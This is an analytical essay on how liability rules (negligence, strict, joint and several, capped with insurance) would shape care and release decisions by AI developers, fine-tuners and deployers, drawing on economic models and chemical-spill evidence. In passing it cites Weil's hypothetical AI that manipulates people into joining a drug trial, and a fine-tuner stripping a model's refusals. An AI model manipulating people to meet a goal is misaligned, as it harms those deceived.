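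If B and C are careful and A is not, A expects to pay the whole $1 million. If A is careful too, its total cost is $0.47 million. If B and C are careless, a careful A pays only $0.3 million for its precaution, while a careless A pays $0.67 million. Care is again the best choice for each firm, and this holds for A and C even if B is careless and bankrupt. The court could also make the careless firm pay only part of the damages. When the other two are careful, care becomes cheaper for A once its share for being careless rises from a third to about 47 percent.

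Under the ARCH Act, care does not affect how a loss is divided, so the dilution would remain wherever two frontier developers shared a loss. The drawback of considering care is that a court has to decide who was careful, but the firms can argue about that among themselves after the outsider has been paid. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient, so the choice of rule matters.

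Charging careless firms more can also make firms too cautious. According to Guttel, when one precaution can replace another, firms leave precautions to others, as in the example. When precautions make each other more effective, liability can lead to too much care under both negligence and strict liability.

Suppose two firms can each take a precaution costing $0.3 million, and the precautions work only together, cutting the expected harm from $2 million to $1.5 million. Taking both would cost $0.6 million and save $0.5 million, so neither firm should bother. But if the only careless firm must pay for all the harm, each firm will take its precaution to avoid being that firm. In model chains, some precautions depend on each other and others don't. A's work on refusals is worth more if B leaves them in place, while C's network block works whether or not the model refuses.

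### Contracts along the chain

The firms can also fix the problem themselves by contract. If all three are solvent and equally liable, a firm gains $0.13 million by skipping a precaution, so any larger contractual penalty would deter it. All three would want to sign, since each would save $0.2 million compared with the outcome where none of them takes precautions.

Contracts are even more useful when only A can pay damages. Under joint and several liability, A saves $0.5 million for each firm that takes care. It would therefore pay B and C $0.3 million each to take care, and the chance of an accident would fall to 5 percent. Under several liability, A would save only $0.17 million per firm, so it would not offer B and C enough.

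This requires A to know who B and C are and to check what they did, which is practical when the model is offered through an interface but not when it is free to download. With a free download, joint and several liability would make A take its own precaution but do nothing about B and C.

### Weak rules aimed only at downstream firms

The classic models assume that firms act at the same time and earn nothing from safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a chain in which the developer moves first and customers pay for safety. They study minimum safety standards instead of damages, but a standard of care that applied only to deployers would work similarly.

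The game has four steps. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the specialist that adapts the model, or for both. The two firms agree how to share the revenue. The developer then builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist raises it further. Either firm can also walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. If s₀ is the developer's level, s₁ the final level and δ the developer's share of the revenue, then:

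- the developer earns δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²
- the specialist earns (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. The developer supplies a safety level of δ·r/2c₀, and the specialist adds (1 − δ)·r/2c₁ to whatever level it receives. In Laufer and colleagues' example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, the final safety level is 0.5, and each earns about 0.19.

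Now the regulator requires a final level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. Although the firms were already at 0.5, the requirement lowers the final level to 0.49, because the developer can now supply nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the standard. The developer earns 0.245, more than before, and the specialist barely breaks even.

The drop can be larger. With the same equal split, a standard of 0.38 cuts safety by about a quarter, and any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces it. A standard above 0.5 raises safety, unless it is so strict that a firm withdraws.

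Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard of this kind backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both firms receive part of the revenue. The range of standards that backfire widens as the developer's share grows. The effect also appeared in their simulations of firms that choose both performance and safety.

Standards on both firms can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the model to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. Both firms would like to promise this without a regulator, but the specialist would then gain by cutting its effort at the last step. The same problem stops A, B and C from keeping an informal promise to take care.

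The result applies less to open weights. A developer that gives its model away and takes no share of the revenue invests nothing in safety even without regulation, so a weak standard on the specialist cannot make it invest less. The economic model also has only one developer, perfect enforcement and no third parties. Safety matters in it only because customers pay for it, so it cannot show whether firms would protect people who are not customers.

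### When only downstream firms bear the cost of accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, models accidents in a market where one provider sells access to a language model to at least two competing firms. In the main version, only those firms lose reputation or face penalties when an accident happens. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. More safety data lowers the chance of an accident, but each extra batch helps less than the last.

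Each firm aims for a target level of safety, which rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the price of safety data. The firm makes up any shortfall between the provider's work and that target. If the target is 100 units, the firm adds 60 when the provider's work is worth 40, and 30 when it is worth 70. The provider's extra work saves the firm money but does not make the product safer until that work alone exceeds the target.

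The provider profits from safety only through the fee, and bargaining gives it only part of what the firms save. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the amount of useful safety grows with the square root of the provider's data. In the model, the provider then collects a quarter of the data the industry would choose if it acted together, as long as the firms are still topping up the provider's safety work at their own expense.

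The firms tend to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer model lowers a firm's costs and wins customers from its rivals. This is not necessarily too much for society, since the paper's main measure of welfare leaves out both the harm that accidents do to consumers and everyone who does not buy from the firms.

In this model, a standard below the firms' target changes nothing and a higher one raises the total, so weak standards do not backfire. The paper attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer's game, the firms agree on revenue shares before the developer does its work, so the developer keeps its share even if it does less safety work. In the 2026 model, the provider negotiates afterwards, and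 a firm that receives a less safe model will pay less for it.

Making the provider liable as well changes little, since it can recover the cost through its fees. If firms can negotiate and everyone can pay, it matters less which of them the law holds liable. Neither condition holds for A and B. Without a fee, the provider in the paper's economic model would have no reason to give its AI model further safety training. The paper also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the downstream firms are alike and that standards are perfectly enforced.

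*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a third model, in which holding a tool's user liable can have odd effects on its design. A physician is liable if relying on an AI tool that performs unequally across groups leads to the wrong treatment for a disadvantaged patient. The physician may then stop using the tool for those patients, who lose whatever benefit it offered. Depending on how strongly the firm changes the tool in response, physicians may use it too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high.

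### Weil's case for strict liability

The models favour a negligence rule when several firms share a loss or a firm is short of money. But they assume the court knows which precautions each firm should have taken. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says he thinks courts will not know this for frontier AI.

Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If he hits someone with his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, if someone broke through a developer's safeguards and ran a large scam, the developer would probably escape liability if it had done the standard testing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Since nobody yet knows how to make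 these systems safe, following best practice may not be enough, and waiting is sometimes the careful choice.

The numerical example supports him on one point. Suppose A's precaution is a new technique that no court has heard of. Under negligence, A is not careless for ignoring it, so A has no reason to develop it. If A is strictly liable for the whole loss, A has a reason to look for the technique because it saves A $0.5 million. If strict liability leaves A with only a third of the loss, this advantage remains only if the technique costs less than $0.17 million.

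*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, defends negligence and disputes Weil's account of it. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. Similarly, Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

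That is good evidence that negligence law can apply to a decision to release a model, but weaker evidence that courts will judge such decisions well. The lawsuits he cites mostly concern chatbots and suicide, where juries can understand what the company might have done differently. A jury would find it much harder to decide whether a new training method would have prevented a cyberattack.

### Large losses

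Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is about insolvency. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, more profitable, carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the developer from bankruptcy by helping it convince a jury that it had been careful.

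In his second, more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion faces a possible loss of $200 billion and can choose one of three safety programmes. A basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent. He says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme.

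His figures support only half of that. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme, at a total expected cost of $60 million ($10 million for the programme plus 1 percent of $5 billion). The advanced one would cost it $75 million. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme, the developer adopts it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is better than the $60 million total for the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer will not adopt it, because doing nothing carries a 2 percent chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $100 million, which is half the price of the programme. Society would gain most from the comprehensive programme by a wide margin. Negligence does better than strict liability here, but neither rule induces enough care when the potential loss is large enough.

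Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail in such cases and proposes punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot recruit enough participants honestly, and manipulates people into joining, some of whom suffer serious side effects. A court would make the company pay for those injuries and for the risk, revealed by the incident, that a similar system might cause a disaster. Payments would then exceed the actual loss, as Holmström's result requires, and the court would collect them while the company can still pay.

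Whether punitive damages work depends on how many near misses there are for each disaster. If a company can pay $10 billion, punitive damages can cover a disaster of up to $10 trillion when there are 1,000 near misses per disaster, but only $100 billion when there are 10. Weil admits that near misses may be too rare, in which case he would consider requiring advance approval. He also says that courts would need better ways to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen. Ramakrishnan thinks advance regulation is urgently needed whatever the liability rule. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) had already said that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, although they thought strict liability would give firms especially clear reasons to exceed regulatory requirements.

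### Proof, testing and records

Ramakrishnan would give victims much of the help that strict liability offers while staying within negligence law. If a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the court could let the jury infer that the developer was careless, or require the developer to prove that it was not. The developer could still win by showing that it had taken care, so it would have a reason to do so even when a loss could bankrupt it.

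Weil points out that a victim must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. If a developer skipped a test, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have acted differently, which is difficult when nobody can trace why a model behaved as it did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. The victim must still prove carelessness before a jury can draw that conclusion.

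Ramakrishnan also thinks liability discourages companies from testing their models, because a record of known dangers helps the people who sue them. Strict liability would reduce this problem only partly, since evidence that a company knew of a danger can still lead to punitive damages.

He describes a worse effect for open weights. If someone uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victim may never be able to show which model it was, whereas a developer that hosts its model has logs. Under strict liability, a developer could therefore lower its expected liability by choosing the riskier kind of release. Negligence creates the same incentive, but a court could also find the developer careless for publishing the weights without a good reason. That safeguard works only if courts are willing to judge release decisions, and Weil doubts that they are.

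Ramakrishnan's objection to holding developers liable for others' mistakes is most convincing when those others can pay. He imagines a developer that licenses its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them into a diagnostic tool that misdiagnoses a patient. He would hold the university liable, and the developer only if it had reason to expect carelessness. He argues that broader liability might lead developers to stop offering their models for useful purposes. The university has assets and a contract with the developer, so it has reason to take care. B has neither, and if A is also free of liability, only C has a reason to prevent the accident.

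## Economic models of investment and release

Ramakrishnan's university can build its diagnostic tool only if a developer shares its model's weights. Models of care assume that A's model exists and has been shared, and cover only how carefully each firm handles it. But a liability rule also affects whether A publishes the model and whether investors will fund a model meant for publication.

### The release decision in numbers

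Suppose A gains $1 million in reputation and paid services by publishing the model, and other people gain $5 million from using it. A takes its $0.3 million precaution while B and C take none, so the expected harm is $1.5 million. The release is worth $4.2 million to society, which is the $6 million in gains less $1.8 million for harm and precaution. If nobody else can pay and A bears the whole loss, its expected costs of $1.8 million exceed its own gain by $0.8 million, so it withholds the model.

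If other people instead gain only $0.5 million, the release would cost society $0.3 million, so A should withhold the model. A withholds it in both cases because it ignores everyone else's gains.

The table compares four rules, in millions of dollars. In the negligence row, the court asks only whether A took the precaution.

| Rule | Does A take care? | A's expected result | Does A publish? | Society, if others gain 5 | Society, if others gain 0.5 |
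|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | +1.0 | Yes | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| Several liability for a third | No | +0.33 | Yes | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| Negligence | Yes | +0.7 | Yes | +4.2 | −0.3 |
| Strict liability for the whole loss | Yes | −0.8 | No | 0 | 0 |

Full liability blocks both the harmful release and the valuable one, while the other three rules allow both. Superfund's rule falls in between if C can pay. A would then bear $5 million after an accident, skip its precaution, expect to pay $1 million and break even.

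The gap widens as a free model spreads. If 50 fine-tuners each build a similar agent, A's expected liability rises to $75 million and other people's gains rise to $250 million, but A's reputation is unlikely to improve fifty-fold.

### Subsidies as an alternative to weaker liability

The strongest argument against expanded liability is that strict liability, as Ramakrishnan puts it, makes a developer bear all the costs of its activity when it keeps only some of the benefits, and a general-purpose model spreads its benefits unusually widely. The traditional answer is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. In 1880 an English judge said that a steam traction engine whose earnings would not cover the damage it did was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This answer is reasonable when the owner collects most of the machine's value through its charges,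 but a developer that gives its weights away collects very little.

Shavell and Weil accept that benefits spill over to other people, but would keep strict liability and pay developers for those benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy equal to other people's gains leads A to the right decision in both cases. With a $5 million subsidy, A expects to gain $4.2 million and publishes the model. With a $0.5 million subsidy, it expects to lose $0.3 million and withholds the model.

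Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could calculate such subsidies for a technology with so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not affect a developer's smaller decisions about what its model will do. Suppose answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine is worth $400,000 to users, causes $100,000 of expected harm through misuse, and earns A $20,000. If A were strictly liable, it would train its model to refuse these questions. A lump sum for publishing the model would not change that, because A would receive it either way. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would change A's decision.

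His point about smaller decisions is persuasive, especially for free models, because a developer that charges for its model has some reason to keep the useful answers customers will pay for. For the release itself, though, applying negligence requires the same information as setting a subsidy. To block the harmful release in the table, a court would have to find that publishing the model was careless even with the precaution, which requires knowing that other people gained $0.5 million and not $5 million. A subsidy office would have to estimate that figure in advance, and a jury would have to do so years later, when sympathy for the injured plaintiff could affect its estimate.

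### How firms would respond

Instead of withholding the model, A could try to buy insurance, but an insurer does not know that the chance of an accident is 15 percent. If it fears that the chance could be 30 percent and charges accordingly, the premium is $3 million, twice A's expected liability.

Insurers have reasons to be wary of covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that AI losses have ranged from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic, so insurers have no typical loss on which to base a price. One defect in a widely used model could also cause losses at thousands of customers at once, whereas insurance depends on most customers having no loss in a given year. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators had approved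 over 80 percent of such requests by April. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

Insurers that are permitted to exclude AI may not do so, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to. Specialist insurers also offer AI cover of up to $25 million or $50 million, which would be enough for the outsider's $10 million. Cover is scarcest for very large losses. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, less than a sixth of the damage in the $2 billion attack.

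Joint and several liability adds to A's exposure because victims sue whoever has money. Insurance can make this worse. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* draws on a 2003 paper by Christopher Parsons, who argued that claimants, courts and legislatures may change their behaviour once insurance spreads a defendant's losses.

A poorer firm has less to lose. Suppose a start-up, D, has $2 million in assets and could publish the same model for the same $1 million gain. Without the precaution, it has a 20 percent chance of losing $2 million, so its expected gain is $0.6 million. With the precaution it would gain only $0.4 million, so it publishes without taking the precaution. The rule therefore deters A, which would have been careful and could have paid for the harm, but not D, which is careless and can pay only a fifth of the outsider's loss.

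A could also take over the work of B and C. It would then collect the subscriptions and control all three precautions, reducing expected harm to $0.5 million. Insurers encourage this because they can more easily assess a firm that controls both the model and its use. CSIS notes that the insurer AXA XL's 2024 AI cover applies to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not to those that use someone else's service. The drawback is losing independent firms that adapt models for customers A would never serve.

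The last response is to sell access instead of publishing the weights. Suppose this drives away users who account for $2 million of the $5 million in gains, and A collects $1 million in fees from the rest. A now expects to earn $0.2 million, so it goes ahead, but the model is worth only $2.2 million to society. If A also used its contracts to make B and C take their precautions, that would rise to $2.6 million. Even then, paid access would beat open release only if it drove away less than $0.4 million of the gains. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists some of the benefits that could be lost, including versions for neglected languages, reproducible research, and less dependence on a few providers.

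Selling access also lets A limit what it owes its customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other providers offer similar terms. If C paid A $200,000 a year and the outsider collected $10 million from C, such a clause would limit C's contractual claim against A to $200,000.

### Rules that reward openness

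In the example, A either publishes or doesn't. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a developer choose how open to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. It studies laws such as the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork and so, in effect, penalises closed ones.

A regulator first announces how open a model must be to escape a penalty. The developer and a fine-tuner agree how to split the revenue from a closed model. The developer then chooses the level of openness, and the fine-tuner decides how much to improve the model. If α₀ is the model's performance at the start, α₁ its final performance, ω its openness and δ the developer's share of the revenue, then:

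- the developer earns (ε·ω + δ·(1 − ω))·α₁ − α₀·ω − c·α₁·(1 − ω), less the penalty p if the model is not open enough
- the fine-tuner earns (1 − δ·(1 − ω))·α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − c·α₁·ω

Here ε is the value of the developer's improved reputation and c is the cost of running the model. As the model becomes more open, the developer gives up revenue for reputation and spends more on preparing the release, but passes the running costs to the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner keeps more of the revenue and can improve the model more cheaply.

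With δ at 0.5 and c at 0.01, the fine-tuner adds about 0.5 to the performance of a fully open model, 0.19 to a half-open one and almost nothing to a closed one. But if the model's performance starts at 1 and ε is 0.1, the developer earns about 0.49 by keeping the model closed and 0.24 by opening it to a level of 0.2. If the revenue split stays the same, the developer would open the model that far only if the penalty for not doing so were above 0.25.

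Qiu and colleagues find that a penalty that is too small costs the developer money without making the model more open. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the developer withdraws and nobody gains. Between these extremes, the effect depends on how good the model is. Opening a weak model can benefit both firms because the fine-tuner improves it so much, while opening a strong one mostly transfers money from the developer to the fine-tuner.

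The economic model has no accidents or tort liability, but it suggests how a Superfund-style rule would affect openness. Liability for published weights would penalize open models, adding to what a developer already gives up by publishing. A developer with a strong model would probably keep it closed anyway. Liability would change more decisions about weaker models, which gain most from fine-tuning and are usually less dangerous. A high capability threshold, like the one in the ARCH Act, would avoid much of this loss of openness. However, the economic model has only one developer, so it cannot account for a firm publishing a strong model to undercut a rival.

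### Early access for defenders

A developer can also vary the timing of a release. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use an AI model to search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. Policymakers decide how long the bank has exclusive access to the model and how much of the resulting harm the bank must pay for. The results apply when the bank's software starts with few flaws.

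Early access gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability encourages it to use that time. But full liability is not always best, because an attacker who expects repairs will try to attack sooner. Suppose raising the bank's liability from half the harm to all of it makes the bank spend another $1 million on defence. If the attacker did not react, expected harm might fall by $1.5 million. If the attacker speeds up and expected harm falls by only $0.7 million, the extra liability costs more than it saves.

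Longer early access justifies the same or higher liability, and if early access lasts long enough, full liability is best. But delay also hurts everyone else waiting for the model, so the best policy may combine a short period of early access with partial liability. In other cases it is best to release the model immediately or withhold it. When AI improves both sides' searches, staged access is best in more situations, though the early access period need not be longer.

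In Gans's model, liability affects how hard the bank defends itself but not how much care the developer takes. The model is therefore more relevant to the outsider's own security, or C's, than to whether A should pay. It also implies that a head start for defenders can be valuable, but A has to give it before publishing the weights.

### Exclusive, capped liability on the nuclear model

Some critics would rely less on courts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its customers, and that developers would be shielded from tort claims in return. A reader objected that the hardest cases involve an injured person who has no contract with anyone. Ball's contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the developer and its customers would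 choose the terms. Ball does not think such contracts would work for catastrophes, and suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may be the long-term answer.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, develops that idea into the main rival to the Superfund rule. Trout proposes that developers of the most advanced models be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance for that liability.

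Friedman's proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers made clear they would not cover nuclear power at a price utilities could afford. Each plant buys insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute, much as rival AI developers would under the proposal. PolicyRisk puts the total available at about $13.5 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress must decide how to compensate victims. Victims do not have to prove negligence.

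Trout argues that a cap set well above a developer's assets, with insurance behind it, gets victims more money than unlimited liability would, because bankruptcy already limits what a firm can pay. In the $2 billion attack, A's $1.5 billion left victims $500 million short, whereas a compulsory $3 billion policy would pay them in full. Trout also thinks that without a cap, premiums would be too high for anyone to develop the models, and that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce the number of models without making them safer.

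If only one firm can be liable for each accident, insurers need to cover only that firm instead of setting aside money for A, B and C. Compulsory insurance also corrects for over-optimism. If three developers estimate the risk in the example at 5, 15 and 25 percent, only the first expects to pay less than its $1 million gain, so the firm that most underestimates the danger publishes. With compulsory insurance, that firm must weigh its gain against a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own.

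In the small example, a cap alone cannot produce both care and release, because A publishes only if the cap is $5 million or less and takes its precaution only if the cap is above $6 million. Insurance could solve this if the insurer required the precaution. With a cap of $4 million, such a policy would cost $0.6 million and leave A $0.1 million ahead after paying for the precaution. But A would prefer a $0.8 million policy without the requirement, because the precaution costs $0.3 million and saves only $0.2 million in premium, and a competing insurer would sell it one.

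Trout expects this problem to disappear for catastrophic risks, because insurers would have to pool their money to cover such risks and so would not compete. In the nuclear industry, a single pool insures plants against claims by outsiders and sends engineers to inspect the plants. The industry's own safety body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking ignored warnings to the utility's board. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce good security.

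The nuclear comparison is weakest when someone else alters the model. Nuclear law places liability on the company that runs a reactor, not the one that designed it. Developer A resembles the operator when it hosts its model, but is closer to the designer once it publishes the weights. CSIS adds that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes.

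Suppose a court would put 70 percent of the fault on B for removing the refusals, 20 percent on A and 10 percent on C. The outsider's $10 million would be too small for Trout's scheme, but it can still illustrate exclusive liability. If B has only $1 million, freeing it from liability costs the outsider little. Making A solely liable may even reduce accidents, because A would then take its precaution.

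If B is a large, solvent company, exclusive liability does much worse. Under joint and several liability with contribution by fault, B would bear $7 million, so its precaution would save it $0.35 million and it would leave the refusals in place. A would expect to pay $0.3 million, so it would publish. Under exclusive liability without a cap, B would have no reason to take care, but A would take its own precaution, so the chance of an accident would be 15 percent under both rules. However, A would expect to lose $0.8 million, so it would withhold a model worth $4.2 million to society.

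A cap low enough to make A publish would leave the outsider bearing part of a loss that B caused and could afford to pay. Lawmakers could instead make whoever removes a model's safeguards liable in the developer's place and require them to buy insurance. Trout does not discuss fine-tuners. An insurance requirement would also be hard to enforce against someone who downloads the weights anonymously.

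Like Trout's scheme, the ARCH Act imposes strict liability, but it does not cap that liability or require insurance. The Future of Life Institute's summary warns of harm too large for any insurer to absorb. Trout would rely on the government for losses that large. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks, since the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines or renewable energy.

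Tran also gives an example that shows a practical weakness of exclusive liability. A company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States, and the chatbot gives a patient false information. The local company's responsibility is fairly clear, while the foreign developer's is unsettled. If the law freed the local company from liability, the patient's only claim would be against a developer on another continent.

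## Field data on care

No jurisdiction has applied a Superfund-style rule to AI for long enough to study, so the evidence on whether liability makes firms careful comes from chemical plants, hospitals and everyday accidents. Researchers compare places that had a rule with places that did not. The main difficulty is that legislatures do not choose liability rules at random.

### State laws and chemical spills

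In the 1980s most US states passed small versions of Superfund for polluted sites that did not qualify for the federal programme. Some made polluters strictly liable, while others had to prove negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995.

In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), Alberini and Austin used these differences to test whether strict liability reduced spills. They counted spills at factories and other fixed sites from 1987 to 1995, using a federal database to which firms must report large releases. They analyzed acids, ammonia, chlorine and industrial solvents separately, and adjusted for factors such as how many factories each state had and how much hazardous waste it generated.

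States with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills. For solvents, the gap disappeared once Alberini and Austin adjusted for each state's mix of industries, but it remained for ammonia and chlorine. Strict liability may have made firms more careless, or states with many spills may have had more reason to pass a strict law.

Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tested the second explanation using the number of people injured in spills. They first estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability, given its past spills and injuries, its mix of large and small firms, and its residents' education. Past spills and injuries were strong predictors. When they compared injuries using this estimated likelihood in place of the law itself, the result reversed.

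| Comparison | Injuries under strict liability |
|---|---|
| States with similar industry and population | More than twice as many |
| The same, allowing for lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| Using each state's estimated likelihood of adopting the law | About half as many |
| Strict-liability states only, by years since adoption | About 2% fewer each year |

The estimate of half as many injuries depends on a questionable first step. This step requires factors that affect whether a state adopts the law but have no other connection with injuries. Past spills do have another connection, because a state with many spills last year will probably have many this year. This flaw would tend to make strict liability look worse, so it probably does not explain the reversal, but it makes the size of the effect unreliable. The 2 percent yearly decline comes from strict-liability states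 alone, with no adjustment for the calendar year, so a nationwide fall in injuries would produce the same figure.

Austin and Alberini (2001), summarising a later draft, wrote that strict liability reduces releases "provided it is modeled endogenously", meaning that the analysis must account for why states adopt it. The abstract of the journal version, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002), reports the reduction without that condition.

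The federal Superfund law also applied to the worst sites in every state, so the comparison can measure only the added effect of state law. In 1995, 34 of the 40 strict-liability states also imposed joint and several liability, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two rules.

### Small plants and risky work

Strict liability seems to have worked differently on small and large plants. In the 1999 analysis, states with strict liability had 1.24 percent more injuries for every 1 percent more plants with fewer than 20 workers, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants. The 1998 spill counts for acids and chlorine also differed by plant size under the two rules. Alberini and Austin say the same of ammonia, but their test statistic is 3.43, below their significance threshold of 5.99.

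One explanation is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Another is that large firms hand dangerous work to small ones to escape liability. In 1973 Allied Chemical moved production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a company owned by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

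There is little evidence that this happened often. Between 1987 and 1995, while many states were adopting strict liability, the share of plants with 20 or fewer workers rose only from 67 to 70 percent. In the journal version, Alberini and Austin suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous. Oil companies instead contracted out less work after the Exxon Valdez spill raised their liability, according to *Liability and organizational choice* (2002). A nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, and the resulting accidents can cost the hiring company more than it saves by shifting the liability.

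A plant with 15 workers may belong to a large corporation, so Alberini and Austin's measure of size is only a rough guide to wealth. Whether the corporation has to pay for harm the plant causes is a separate legal question.

### Parent companies after Bestfoods

Superfund makes the "operator" of a polluted site liable but barely defines the word. By the late 1990s, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was the operator of its subsidiary's plant. In three circuits (the regions these courts cover), the power to control the subsidiary was enough. In four others, the parent had to have used that power, for example by taking part in daily operations. The remaining circuits required grounds for "piercing the corporate veil," meaning that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud.

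In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which concerned a chemical plant run by a series of subsidiaries, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests. A parent now pays only if a court pierces the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the plant, for example through a joint venture or by having its own employee direct operations. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and monitoring its performance do not count as running the plant. The ruling matters mainly when the subsidiary cannot pay for the cleanup, because the parent then usually loses no more than it invested.

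The ruling narrowed parents' liability in seven circuits and changed little in the rest. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the two groups of circuits from 1994 to 2003, using the toxic-release reports that factories must file with EPA each year. It compares each plant with others owned by the same parent and with others using the same chemicals, so that a parent's financial troubles or a general move away from one chemical would not distort the result.

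Where the ruling protected parent companies, plants increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5 to 9 percent over the next five years. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer process changes that cut pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention.

Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution is an unlikely cause. Air and water releases, which Superfund cleanups rarely concern, did not change significantly either. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. This is consistent with parents responding to the ruling, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary runs out of money. The share of subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores also rose by about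 one percentage point, compared with an average of 4.3 percent. Some parents may have deliberately left their subsidiaries with less money.

The 5 to 9 percent increase is hard to convert into tonnes of waste because about 85 percent of the plants' reports on individual chemicals show no ground releases, and Akey and Appel measured the increase against the average of a logarithm. The data reflect pollution more than accidents, since they include waste that plants deliberately put in landfills. Factories report their own figures, though an EPA audit found them within 3 percent of surveyors' estimates in most industries. Akey and Appel also acknowledge that EPA may have become reluctant to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries because it could now recover less from them, and weaker enforcement could then account for part of the increase.

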